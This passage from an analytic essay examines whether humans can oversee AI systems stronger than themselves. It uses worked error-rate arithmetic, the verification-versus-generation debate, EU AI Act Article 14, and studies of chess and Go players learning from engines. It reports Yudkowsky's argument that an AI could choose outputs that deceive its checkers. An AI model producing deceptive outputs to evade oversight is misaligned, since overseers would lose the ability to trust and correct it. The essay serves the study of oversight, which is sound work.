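This example shows how demanding it becomes to spot errors when the system is good. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. An overseer catches 80% of the errors but wrongly flags 10% of the correct decisions. Working alone, the overseer would decide correctly 60% of the time.

The overseer flags 16 of the 20 errors and 98 of the 980 correct decisions, so only 16 of the 114 flags mark actual errors. If the overseer replaces all 114 decisions, about 10 of the 16 errors become correct (16 × 0.6 = 9.6), but about 39 of the 98 correct decisions become wrong (98 × 0.4 = 39.2). Accuracy falls from 98% to about 95%.

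To state this generally, let e be the system's error rate, h the share of errors that the overseer catches (the hit rate), f the share of correct decisions that the overseer wrongly flags (the false-alarm rate), and a the overseer's own accuracy. Overruling every flag repairs a share e·h·a of all decisions and spoils a share (1 − e)·f·(1 − a). If all decisions matter equally, overruling pays when

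e·h·a > (1 − e)·f·(1 − a).

In the example, the left side is 0.0096 and the right side is 0.0392. With the other numbers unchanged, overruling would help only if f fell below about 2.4%. Otherwise, repairing an error would have to do about four times as much good as spoiling a correct decision does harm. That might be true in some jobs, for example if the system's errors tend to be disastrous and the overseer's tend to be small.

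The flagged decisions alone give the same result. The system is right in 98 of those 114 cases, or 86%, and the overseer would be right in 60%. Replacing the system's decisions improves accuracy only if the overseer is right in more than 86% of these cases.

| Change to the example | Errors flagged | Correct decisions flagged | Accuracy without overruling | Accuracy after overruling every flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
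| None | 16 | 98 | 98% | 95.0% |
| Overseer catches every error | 20 | 98 | 98% | 95.3% |
| Overseer flags 2% of correct decisions | 16 | about 20 | 98% | 98.2% |
| Overseer is right 90% of the time alone | 16 | 98 | 98% | 98.5% |
| System gets 200 decisions wrong | 160 | 80 | 80% | 86.4% |
| System gets 2 decisions wrong | about 2 | about 100 | 99.8% | 95.9% |

Catching every error hardly helps this overseer, but raising fewer false alarms helps a lot. The table also shows that an overseer can improve the results of a system that is more accurate than they are. The original overseer, who is right only 60% of the time, raises the accuracy of a system that is right 80% of the time, because two thirds of the flags are then real. So correction doesn't require reproduction at the system's level. But the same overseer makes the results worse once the system becomes good enough.

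The calculation assumes that the overseer is equally accurate on every case, but people probably flag the cases they find hardest, where they are less accurate. It also assumes that a replacement for a correct decision may be correct too, as when a Go position has several good moves. If there are only two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, overruling a correct decision always spoils it. The overseer in the example would then repair 16 decisions and spoil 98, and overruling would do more good than harm only if f were below about 1.6%.

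Stopping a decision is easier to justify, because the overseer's own accuracy no longer matters. Suppose that stopping does the same small amount of harm, c, whether or not the decision was wrong, and that stopping an error prevents damage D. The overseer in the example makes 114 stops to prevent 16 errors, so stopping is worthwhile if D is more than about seven times c. Holding up a payment for an hour to prevent a fraud easily meets that condition, but stopping a surgeon halfway through an operation may not.

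### Rare errors and limited time

The table's last row keeps the hit rate fixed as the system improves, which is too generous. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reports from earlier studies that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of them. If the system gets only 2 decisions in 1,000 wrong and the overseer still catches 80% of errors, overruling does more good than harm only when f is below about 0.24%. If the hit rate also falls to 50%, the limit drops to 0.15%.

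An examiner who wants quick results will plant many errors in the outputs an overseer checks. But a person who expects an error on every other page will look harder than one who hasn't seen any for a month, so the test will overstate the share of errors overseers would catch in real work. Making the system fail more often on the job wouldn't solve this. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting it, and cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

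Overseers also run out of time. Naito writes the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L the reviewer's time per output and C the total time available. At six minutes each, 1,000 decisions take 100 hours. If the system produces twice as many and the staff stays the same, either half of them go unreviewed or each gets three minutes. Patent offices provide some evidence that review gets worse with less time. When a promotion cuts the hours examiners are allowed for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

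Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. In Naito's model, if the work of reviewing grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff delays by 2.6 years the point at which the work exceeds their capacity. The model assumes steady growth, and Naito hasn't fitted it to data from any institution. It also excludes outputs that a mechanical check can settle and workloads that an institution controls, such as scans of a hospital's own patients. Fast growth is plausible in fields where anyone can submit work. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI.

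### Is judging easier than producing?

Overseers who can't reproduce a system's decisions have to judge them instead, so whether they can correct a superhuman system depends heavily on whether judging a decision is easier than producing it. For some tasks it obviously is. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. A completed sudoku is a checkable output, meaning that there is a way to establish whether it is correct that is much easier than producing it. A mathematical proof written in a form that a computer can check is another. People disagree about how much of the work they might hand over to AI produces checkable outputs.

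Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, takes the optimistic side, writing in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that verification is much easier than generation in practically every field of research and development. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, calls this a very general principle in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* and applies it to alignment research too. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of bugs in a large program. People are bad at finding them, but if a model points one out, they can much more easily tell whether it is real.

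Christiano was replying to *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Yudkowsky published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky argues that an AI smarter than people in some domain considers options they don't, and that its plans take effect through a world they only partly understand. If a plan achieves something people couldn't achieve themselves, they must not have known that those actions would lead to that result. They therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do. Yudkowsky concludes that people can't rely on checking alone to safely use any output powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI. An AI that understood its situation could also choose outputs that would deceive the people checking them.

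Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They would not understand from the design why the air comes out cold, because it relies on physics they don't know. That seems right, but they could switch the machine on and feel the air. People often judge a result by trying it, without knowing beforehand how it works. But they learn only about the effects they look for, and someone feeling the cold air would not notice a slow leak of refrigerant. People also can't try out a plan that can't be undone.

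Christiano argues more persuasively that no single output has to save the world. AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as proposing alignment research ideas, finding flaws in them and demonstrating risks convincingly. People could check or reverse many of these one at a time. This considerably weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion, but his argument still applies to any large, irreversible step that people can't break into smaller ones.

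Wentworth's objection to Christiano starts from household products. Wentworth expects that research into a keyboard, a water bottle, a carpet or a refrigerator would usually reveal flaws well worth paying to avoid. Buyers miss these flaws because they don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects that when people hand alignment research to AI systems, the work will likewise look good but be bad in ways that nobody thought to check.

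A commenter under Wentworth's post replied that Christiano's claim compares two amounts of work, so a refrigerator with hidden flaws doesn't refute it. The buyer may judge the refrigerator imperfectly but would do far worse at building one. This is a good defence of the claim that judging is easier than producing, but it doesn't show that judging is easy *enough* for an overseer. In the worked example, an overseer with an 80% hit rate did harm.

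Judging an output can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A programmer can stick to methods they understand, whereas a checker has to deal with whatever arrives. The checker can send back anything too hard to follow and ask for a simpler version. This is often sensible, but every correct output sent back is a false alarm, and a superhuman system's best outputs may be among the hardest to follow.

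The record of research and development that Christiano appeals to comes mostly from work where failures eventually show and people can try again. It therefore supports optimism about outputs that people can test or reverse much more than about other outputs. In the *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction within alignment research. He is more optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, and thinks this automation could then help with conceptual work, which is harder to evaluate. Christiano also accepts that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so that practical failure won't force them to solve it in time.

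Showing that an output is wrong can also be easier than confirming that it is right. One reply, the rook to c4, refutes the promotion to a queen. To confirm the promotion to a rook, a player has to deal with every reply Black could make. This suggests that an overseer should overrule a stronger system only when able to demonstrate the flaw. False alarms would then be very rare. If there were none, the overseer in the worked example could miss 16 of the 20 errors and still raise accuracy from 98% to 98.2%. The commentators who doubted AlphaGo's move 37 were surprised by it but had no refutation, so under this rule they would have let it stand. The rule does not protect against errors that nobody can demonstrate in time, which may include the worst ones.

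### What rules on human oversight require

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes programs for screening job applicants. Article 14 of its AI Act lists what the people who oversee such a system must be able to do. In the text that the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, the list has five items. Overseers must be able to

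- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations properly, and monitor it so as to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

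The first item comes closest to requiring overseers both to spot errors and to make a limited kind of prediction, since someone who understands a system's limitations should know where it is likely to fail. Interpreting an output correctly could mean appreciation, or only knowing that a risk score of 7 is out of 10 rather than 100. The last two items are about stopping, reversing and overruling, and overruling may require the overseer to supply something better. But the list doesn't require overseers to be able to do the task themselves. "Unexpected performance" is also an unreliable sign of error in a superhuman system, as move 37 showed.

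The European Commission's original proposal, as quoted in *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), would have required overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. The final version requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. The change was sensible, because nobody fully understands a large neural network, but it leaves open how much understanding is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how to test whether oversight is effective, as the article requires it to be, and mentions that countries including Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but vaguer rules. Mitchell and colleagues object more fundamentally that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at every decision.

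Article 14 is stricter about identifying people from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions for policing, migration and border control, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If both were like the overseer in the worked example and judged independently, they would both miss only 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2), but at least one of them would object to 19% of correct identifications (1 − 0.9²). This is a good trade if not acting does little harm. For deciding when to overrule a system, it would work better to require both overseers to object. False alarms would then fall to 1%, hits would fall to 64%, and accuracy in the example would rise to 98.4%. But two people with the same training will often make the same mistakes, so the real benefit of either arrangement would be smaller.

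Article 14 doesn't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, confirms that the delay covers the part of the act containing Article 14. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a product such as a machine, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), says the rules were postponed because the technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to set up the bodies and procedures for assessing systems.

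Politicians have been less specific than the EU's lawyers. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries must unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This principle doesn't specify a grade of understanding. A working off switch would satisfy one reading, and people could use it without understanding much, provided that they lost little by switching the system off and could wait for the consequences to show that something was wrong. A more demanding reading would require people to be able to spot a system's errors and repair its decisions while it was running. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham wants the G20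 countries to reach an agreement in 2027. The negotiators will have to decide which reading they mean.

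## What does chess show?

Chess is a good place to look for evidence on which grades people can reach, because its engines have been stronger than every human for about twenty years and professionals work with them every day. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) puts the rating of the engine Stockfish 16 above 3550, about 700 points higher than that of Magnus Carlsen, the best human player. With that gap, the Elo formula would give Carlsen less than 2% of the points in a match, equivalent to roughly one draw in every 30 games and no wins. Most of the evidence from chess is about appreciation and reproduction, though, and very little is about error-spotting, which an overseer needs most.

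### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess purely by playing against itself. The team looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and tested whether top grandmasters could learn them.

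AlphaZero's neural network processes a chess position in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, z, called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction, represented by another list of numbers, v, of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a total, written v · z, which should be high when the concept is present and low when it isn't. The assumption is strong, but researchers have found many familiar concepts this way in many kinds of network.

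To find a v without knowing in advance what it stood for, the team used AlphaZero's search. For a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and another line that it had examined and rated clearly worse. They then looked for a v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t,

where z⁺ₜ holds the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of the worse one. They favoured a v with few entries other than zero, in order to isolate one idea. If AlphaZero's preferred line gains space and the worse line doesn't, for example, v may come to stand for space. For plans whose purpose is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

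The positions came from AlphaZero's own games. The team kept those in which the finished program chose a different move from a version rated 75 points lower, since AlphaZero must have learned the better move late in training, when it was already very strong.

This produced many candidate concepts. To test whether each could be taught, the team chose an early version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the same move as the finished program in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

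The team then checked whether the remaining concepts were new. They tried to rebuild each v by combining patterns from AlphaZero's games, then by combining the same number of patterns from human games. They dropped the concept if AlphaZero's patterns didn't always give the closer copy. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both filters. Human games represent the surviving concepts poorly, but some humans may still have had the same ideas.

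Four grandmasters then took the lesson. The paper's preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked at home on a different set of three or four concepts. They first spent two hours on four puzzles per concept, choosing a move in each and writing down their thoughts. They then had an hour to study AlphaZero's move and main lines for the same puzzles, without a name or description for any concept. Finally, they had two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave a wrong reason for it.

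| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, though the fourth hardly did. After the lesson, they did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

A puzzle from the first round illustrates one of the successful concepts. White has a bishop to develop, and the grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first played it to g5 so that Black would chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakens the cover around Black's king, though it looks harmless. In one possible line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stands better, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn hadn't moved. The grandmaster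 called the bishop move "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's analysis, and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

Before the lesson, another player found AlphaZero's pawn advance in a first-round puzzle but missed the queen manoeuvre that went with it. In the last round, after the lesson, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on the same concept because of a rook reply that AlphaZero didn't rate as a threat. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player probably hadn't learned the concept.

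### How much the study proves

Four people is a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. After the lesson, the players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved the average) of 0.12. That seems too low, because 8 gains, 2 losses and 3 ties adding up to 11 extra puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still more than luck, but by a much smaller margin than the published figure suggests.

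The bigger weakness is that the experiment with grandmasters had no control group. When the team taught the early version of AlphaZero, they compared the lesson with training on random positions. After an hour of looking at AlphaZero's quiet, surprising moves, a grandmaster might do better on the next set of puzzles just by looking for moves like that. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, and reply that players at this level look for unobvious ideas anyway. That may be true, but testing a second group of grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's moves on unrelated concepts would have been more convincing. Without a control group, the study also can't meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion.

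### Reproduction or prediction?

The grandmasters in the study clearly appreciated AlphaZero's ideas. After seeing the solutions, they called the ideas "very interesting" and "something new", and explained in detail what the moves achieve. One described an idea as very nice but hard to spot.

It is less clear what the last round tested. The players had to find good moves in new positions without AlphaZero's help, which tests reproduction, but the researchers marked their answers against AlphaZero's moves, as one would in a test of prediction. A player who found a different move of equal value therefore scored nothing, but someone who had simply noticed that AlphaZero tends to switch sides of the board could score a point by guessing its move, although the check on reasons makes this harder.

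Equally good alternative moves were a problem. Schut and colleagues kept positions in which AlphaZero's preferred move was only slightly better than others, because removing them would have left mostly short tactical puzzles and because AlphaZero's estimates were noisy. In at least one puzzle, a drawn ending, several moves were as good as AlphaZero's, which they list as a shortcoming of their method. They also noticed that in the last round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Some of these players may have known what AlphaZero would play and disagreed with it, in which case they had learned to predict it better than their scores suggest.

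For each puzzle, the researchers could have asked both "What is the best move?" and "What will AlphaZero play?" This would have separated the ability to find good moves from the ability to predict AlphaZero. They could have marked the first answer with a different, stronger engine, giving full credit for any move as good as the best.

The study couldn't have shown a grandmaster catching AlphaZero in a mistake, because answers were graded against AlphaZero's move, so a correct objection would have counted as wrong. The researchers also removed positions in which AlphaZero's estimate changed abruptly along the lines it showed, or didn't match the results when it played the position out against itself. This makes sense for a lesson, which should avoid teaching mistakes, but a test of error-spotting would need those positions.

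One grandmaster did object to a move AlphaZero made in a drawn queen ending, a pawn push that forced the draw at once. The grandmaster preferred to keep the game going, since Black was running no risk and a human opponent might easily go wrong, and called the push "practically definitely a wrong move". AlphaZero had calculated correctly, but it plays as if its opponent were as strong as itself, so it has no basis for preferring one drawing move to another. The grandmaster had spotted a mismatch between the program's goal and that of a person who wants to win a tournament. An overseer may be able to spot such a mismatch even when the system's calculations are far beyond them, because doing so takes knowledge of what people want rather than superior skill at the task.

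### Human concepts inside a chess network

Schut and colleagues had trouble saying what AlphaZero's concepts were. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any such label oversimplifies. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, instead started with familiar human concepts and looked for them inside a chess network.

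Their network has 270 million parameters and plays at about grandmaster level without search, so it is strong but not superhuman. They took positions that experts had sorted by theme and chose six themes, including control of the centre and the knight outpost, a square from which the opponent can't easily drive a knight away. For each theme, they trained simple classifiers to detect it from the activations in a single layer. In the early layers, the best type of classifier was right about 80 to 85% of the time for well-defined themes. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65%, where chance is 50%.

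Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's thinking becomes more alien as it gets closer to choosing a move. This goes further than their result, because the network may have used the idea of an outpost in earlier layers without preserving it in the last ones, which have to produce a move.

AlphaZero doesn't show the same general decline either. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that some human concepts, including threats of checkmate and the balance of material, become easier to detect in its later layers. In Schut and colleagues' preprint, vectors for knight outposts and several other themes from the same collection of positions still distinguished better lines from worse ones at least 90% of the time in AlphaZero's last layers. Schut and colleagues measured this differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that a network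 can become very strong without losing human concepts.

If a network did choose its moves without human concepts, the main effect would probably be that its moves were harder to predict. A commentator could still explain a move afterwards by pointing to the outpost it created, and that might be a good reason to play the move, but the explanation wouldn't help anyone predict what the network would do next.

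A more useful finding for an overseer is that the network's play drops to nearly amateur level in Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that memorised openings don't help. The classifiers that Lomasov and colleagues trained on ordinary chess also did worse when tested on Chess960, and their accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. (The paper's summary puts the loss at 10 to 20%, but its detailed results show losses of about 1 to 12 percentage points.) Someone who can't predict the network's moves can still foresee this weakness, as with the queen-only engine's blind spot.

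### Elite play since engines

The grandmasters in Schut's experiment had an hour to study AlphaZero's answers. The games of professional players, who as a group have had engines for decades, show how much of the engines' skill players can reproduce on their own after much longer study.

Bilalić and colleagues compared more than 11.6 million moves from tournament games between 1985 and 2021 with Stockfish's choices. The moves came from the world's top 20 players in each year, the top 20 under the age of 20, the top 20 over 65, and their opponents. The researchers left out the first ten moves of every game because players at this level mostly know them by heart. Their main measure, accuracy, reflects how much each move damages the player's chances. It doesn't penalize a player for choosing a different but equally good move, so it measures reproduction better than counting matches with an engine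 does.

The top 20 players improved slowly. Their accuracy rose with the strength of the best engine available to them (a correlation of 0.75), but any two things that rise over the same 36 years will correlate, even if neither causes the other. The share of their moves that matched Stockfish's first choice grew by only about 2 percentage points between the mid-1990s and 2010, while engines went from useful practice opponents to unbeatable ones. An earlier study of world champions and their opponents had found a gain of more than 8 points, and Bilalić and colleagues think its narrower sample may explain the difference.

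Young players gained more. Their play improved abruptly around 1999, when they got powerful home computers, strong engines and online game collections at nearly the same time. This makes it hard to say how much the engines contributed.

The neural-network chess engines that followed AlphaZero in the late 2010s had not visibly improved the best players' play by 2021, although Go players improved considerably with similar engines. The quality of top chess players' moves even fell in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because faster games had become common or because the pandemic forced players to compete from home. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that older engines were already so much stronger than people that slightly better ones made little difference.

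In 2019 Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and said it had made him a very different player. He began to sacrifice pieces and pawns for long-term activity more often, and from July 2018 to October 2020 he played 125 games without a loss. But measured against Stockfish, his moves were at their best in about 2012 and 2013, before AlphaZero existed. He evidently understood AlphaZero's ideas well enough to use them against strong opponents, but they didn't bring his average move any closer to an engine's standard.

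People have not kept up with chess engines overall. The best publicly available engine reached a rating of 2872 in 2006, which Carlsen matched in 2013 and again in 2019. By then engines were hundreds of points ahead. People can clearly learn from a superhuman player, but after a generation of study by the world's most talented and motivated students, nobody plays nearly as well.

### Endings with a known answer

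In all this research, an engine that nobody can check marks the human's work. But a computer can solve endings with only a few pieces by working backwards from every possible checkmate, until it has the result of every position and the number of moves needed to reach it. People can then compare themselves with an opponent known to be perfect.

In 1978, the American grandmaster Walter Browne played an ending with a queen against a rook. His opponent was Belle, a Bell Laboratories chess machine that had the complete solution to this ending in its memory. Players generally thought the ending was a fairly easy win, but Rubery explains in *Mark Rubery Chess* that this was usually because the defender didn't know how to make it difficult. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had 50 moves to checkmate Belle or capture its rook. According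 to DavidMMIX in *Browne v Belle*, he gave up after 45 and conceded the draw.

Browne then prepared properly and asked for a rematch. This time he captured the rook on move 50, the last possible moment. DavidMMIX points out that in the final 16 moves Browne repeatedly reached positions in which Belle would have been safe if it could have passed, but it had to move, and every move made its position worse.

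Before the first game, Browne could surely have explained why a queen beats a rook, but that didn't enable him to win against the best defence. Studying the ending enabled him to win the rematch, just in time, with a technique that other players can learn too. This is one of the clearest cases of a person moving from appreciation to reproduction against a stronger system, though the ending has only four pieces.

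Some solved endings are much harder to learn. In 1983 Ken Thompson, who had built Belle with Joe Condon, used a computer to solve two bishops against a knight. Chess theorists believed that a known defence held the draw, but Thompson's solution showed that the bishops generally win, in up to 66 moves, if the 50-move rule is ignored. John Roycroft, a British endgame specialist, tried to master the ending using the solution and described the attempt in *Expert against the Oracle* (1988). His task was harder than Browne's because earlier players had left no winning method to start from. The solution gave him the right move in every position without explaining why it was right. Anyone who wants to play such an ending without the computer has to either work out the general rules themselves or memorise millions of positions.

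John Nunn, an English grandmaster, later wrote three books that drew on Thompson's solutions for more than twenty types of ending. He remained confident that people would be able to explain endings in more human terms. If he is right, experts could turn solved endings into something that players can appreciate and reproduce, but only after a lot of work on each one.

Solved endings could be used to test whether grandmasters can spot an engine's errors, which chess research has mostly not done. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) used such endings to count the wrong moves of two leading engines, including moves chosen without any search. A researcher could mix some of these wrong moves with right ones, show them to grandmasters, and ask which they would veto. The vetoes could then be checked against the solutions. The results might not carry over to full-board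 positions, but they would measure error-spotting directly.

### What Kasparov made of Deep Blue's mistakes

Without such a test, the best-known evidence on how experts deal with a chess machine's errors is a story about Garry Kasparov's match against Deep Blue in May 1997. Deep Blue beat the world champion with two wins, one loss and three draws, but the result was too close to show that it was reliably better than him.

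Kasparov won the first game. On move 44, in a losing position, Deep Blue moved a rook to White's back row for no obvious reason. Kasparov pushed a pawn to one square from promotion, and Deep Blue's team resigned. As the story is usually told, the rook move came from a bug, but Kasparov took it as a sign of very deep calculation and lost confidence.

The account of the bug comes from Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. Klint Finley reported for Wired in 2012 that Campbell told the statistician Nate Silver, for the book *The Signal and the Noise*, that the program had been unable to select a move and had picked one at random. The claim about how this affected Kasparov is Silver's interpretation. In a passage that Andy Boyd of the University of Houston quotes, Silver argues that Kasparov concluded that "the counterintuitive play must be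 a sign of superior intelligence". Boyd adds that nobody will ever fully understand how the move affected Kasparov's play. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* treats the idea that Deep Blue won the match because of the bug as speculation, and notes that its programmers had fixed the bug before the second game.

Some versions also seem to confuse moves from two different games. For the buggy move, Finley's report quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who called it "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead". Deep Blue wasn't ahead at move 44 of the first game, and Seirawan's description fits the second game, which Deep Blue won. Kasparov's account, quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014), also fits the second game better. He wrote that the machine had declined a position with "a decisive short-term advantage"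 and had shown "a very human sense of danger". Deep Blue had no such advantage to decline in the first game, because its position was lost. TIME suggests, more cautiously, that a glitch may have caused the move that made Kasparov suspect cheating, but this probably mixes up the same two games.

There is good evidence that Deep Blue played a random move, and weaker evidence that Kasparov took that particular move for genius. The end of the second game is a better example because it doesn't depend on guesses about what Kasparov was thinking. Kasparov, the strongest player in the world, resigned without noticing that Deep Blue had given him a chance to draw. UALR Public Radio (2014) recounts that people who analysed the game that night found the draw.

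Kasparov overlooked a real error, whereas commentators on AlphaGo's move 37 suspected an error where there was none. He may have assumed that a machine that had played so well wouldn't allow a simple escape. That assumption would have been reasonable in most positions, but an overseer who makes it will miss the errors that matter.

### People and engines together

Kasparov had to find Deep Blue's mistakes alone and with a clock running. Correspondence chess players, by contrast, have days to think about a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. The engine suggests moves and the player decides which to play, so the player is in much the same position as an overseer with a veto and plenty of time.

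If people could often spot an engine's errors, the best correspondence players should regularly beat opponents who just play what their engines recommend. There is little sign of this at the top level, where nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws.

This doesn't prove that people add nothing. Chess is probably a draw with good play on both sides, so a player can repeatedly improve on the engine's choices and still not win if the opponent's engine makes no serious mistake. People may also contribute by choosing the opening, comparing several engines, or deciding which lines deserve more computing time, but draws can't show whether any of this helps. When engines were weaker, a person who noticed that one had misjudged a position could use that knowledge to win, whereas today the same person will usually only draw from a slightly better position.

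A fairer test would pit a strong correspondence player using an engine against the same engine alone, with equal computing time. The games would have to start from openings that give one side a clear advantage, because otherwise most would be draws. Each opening would be played twice so that each competitor gets the better position once. Organisers of engine tournaments already choose unbalanced openings to avoid draws.

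## What have Go players learned from programs stronger than themselves?

Chess engines overtook people gradually, so it is hard to say how much of the players' improvement came from the engines. Go programs overtook people faster. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and in October 2017 players got Leela Zero, a free program that soon became superhuman too. Professionals are not allowed to use programs during official games, so any improvement in their moves has to come from what they have learned.

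### Watching AlphaGo, questioning Leela Zero

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, analysed about 1.36 million moves from games between Korean professionals, played from January 2014 to March 2020. For each move, they had Leela Zero choose its own move in the same position. They then compared the two choices:

gap = V(position after Leela Zero's move) − V(position after the player's move),

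where V is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If V is 54% after the program's move and 51% after the player's, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was 3.52 points but the median was only 1.68, so a minority of expensive moves accounted for much of the loss.

AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves, so professionals had to guess what the moves were for and how AlphaGo would have answered different replies. With Leela Zero, they could look at any position and see several candidate moves, a winning probability for each, and the line of play it predicted would follow.

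In the 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero, the gap hardly narrowed. It narrowed much more after the release, but only in each player's first 50 moves.

By October 2017, Korean professionals had seen AlphaGo's most famous ideas, including move 37, and discussed them at length, yet their own moves were barely better than before. This comes close to measuring a case of a whole profession appreciating ideas without reproducing them. Their play may have improved so little partly because new ideas take time to absorb.

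Shin and colleagues also looked for players who had missed out on Leela Zero. South Korean men have to spend 18 to 24 months in the military before they turn 29. Professionals who are serving usually get a short leave every other month, play in a tournament at most once a month, and have neither the time nor a powerful enough computer to study with a program. The researchers put players who were serving, and so had no access for at least six months, in one group and everyone else in another. For each group they estimated

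Δ_it = α_i + τ_t + ε_it,

where Δ_it is player i's average gap in month t over the first 50 moves, α_i is that player's usual level, τ_t is the effect of the month on the whole group, and ε_it is whatever remains. Without α_i, a month in which the weaker players happened to play more often would look like a month in which everybody got worse.

For players with access, the monthly effects were mostly indistinguishable from zero before Leela Zero and mostly significant improvements after it. For players in the military, the effects were insignificant in every month except April 2018.

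Besides losing access to a computer, soldiers see less of other professionals. But this was equally true before October 2017, so it can't by itself explain why the groups drew apart only afterwards. If soldiers fell behind because they missed their colleagues' conversations about Leela Zero, the other players' improvement still came from Leela Zero. There must have been far fewer soldiers than other players in any given month, which makes it harder for the soldiers' results to reach statistical significance. But Shin and colleagues report that directly comparing how the two groups changed supports the same conclusion.

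The study attributes the players' learning to the program's "reasoning processes" rather than its actions, but this explanation is less secure. Leela Zero showed candidate moves, probabilities and expected lines of play, which aren't reasons. It also offered much that AlphaGo's games didn't. Professionals could use it to analyze positions from their own games, move one stone and analyze the position again, and play against it all night. The study shows that people learn far more from a superhuman program when they can query it than when they can only watch it. To find out whether the expected lines mattered, researchers would have to give some players only the program's best move in any position they liked, and give others the expected lines as well.

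### How much better, and who gained

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,241 professionals in 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019. Before strong programs became public, the average move lowered the player's winning probability by 2.47 percentage points compared with a Go program's best choice. Afterwards, this loss fell by about 0.76 points, or roughly 30%.

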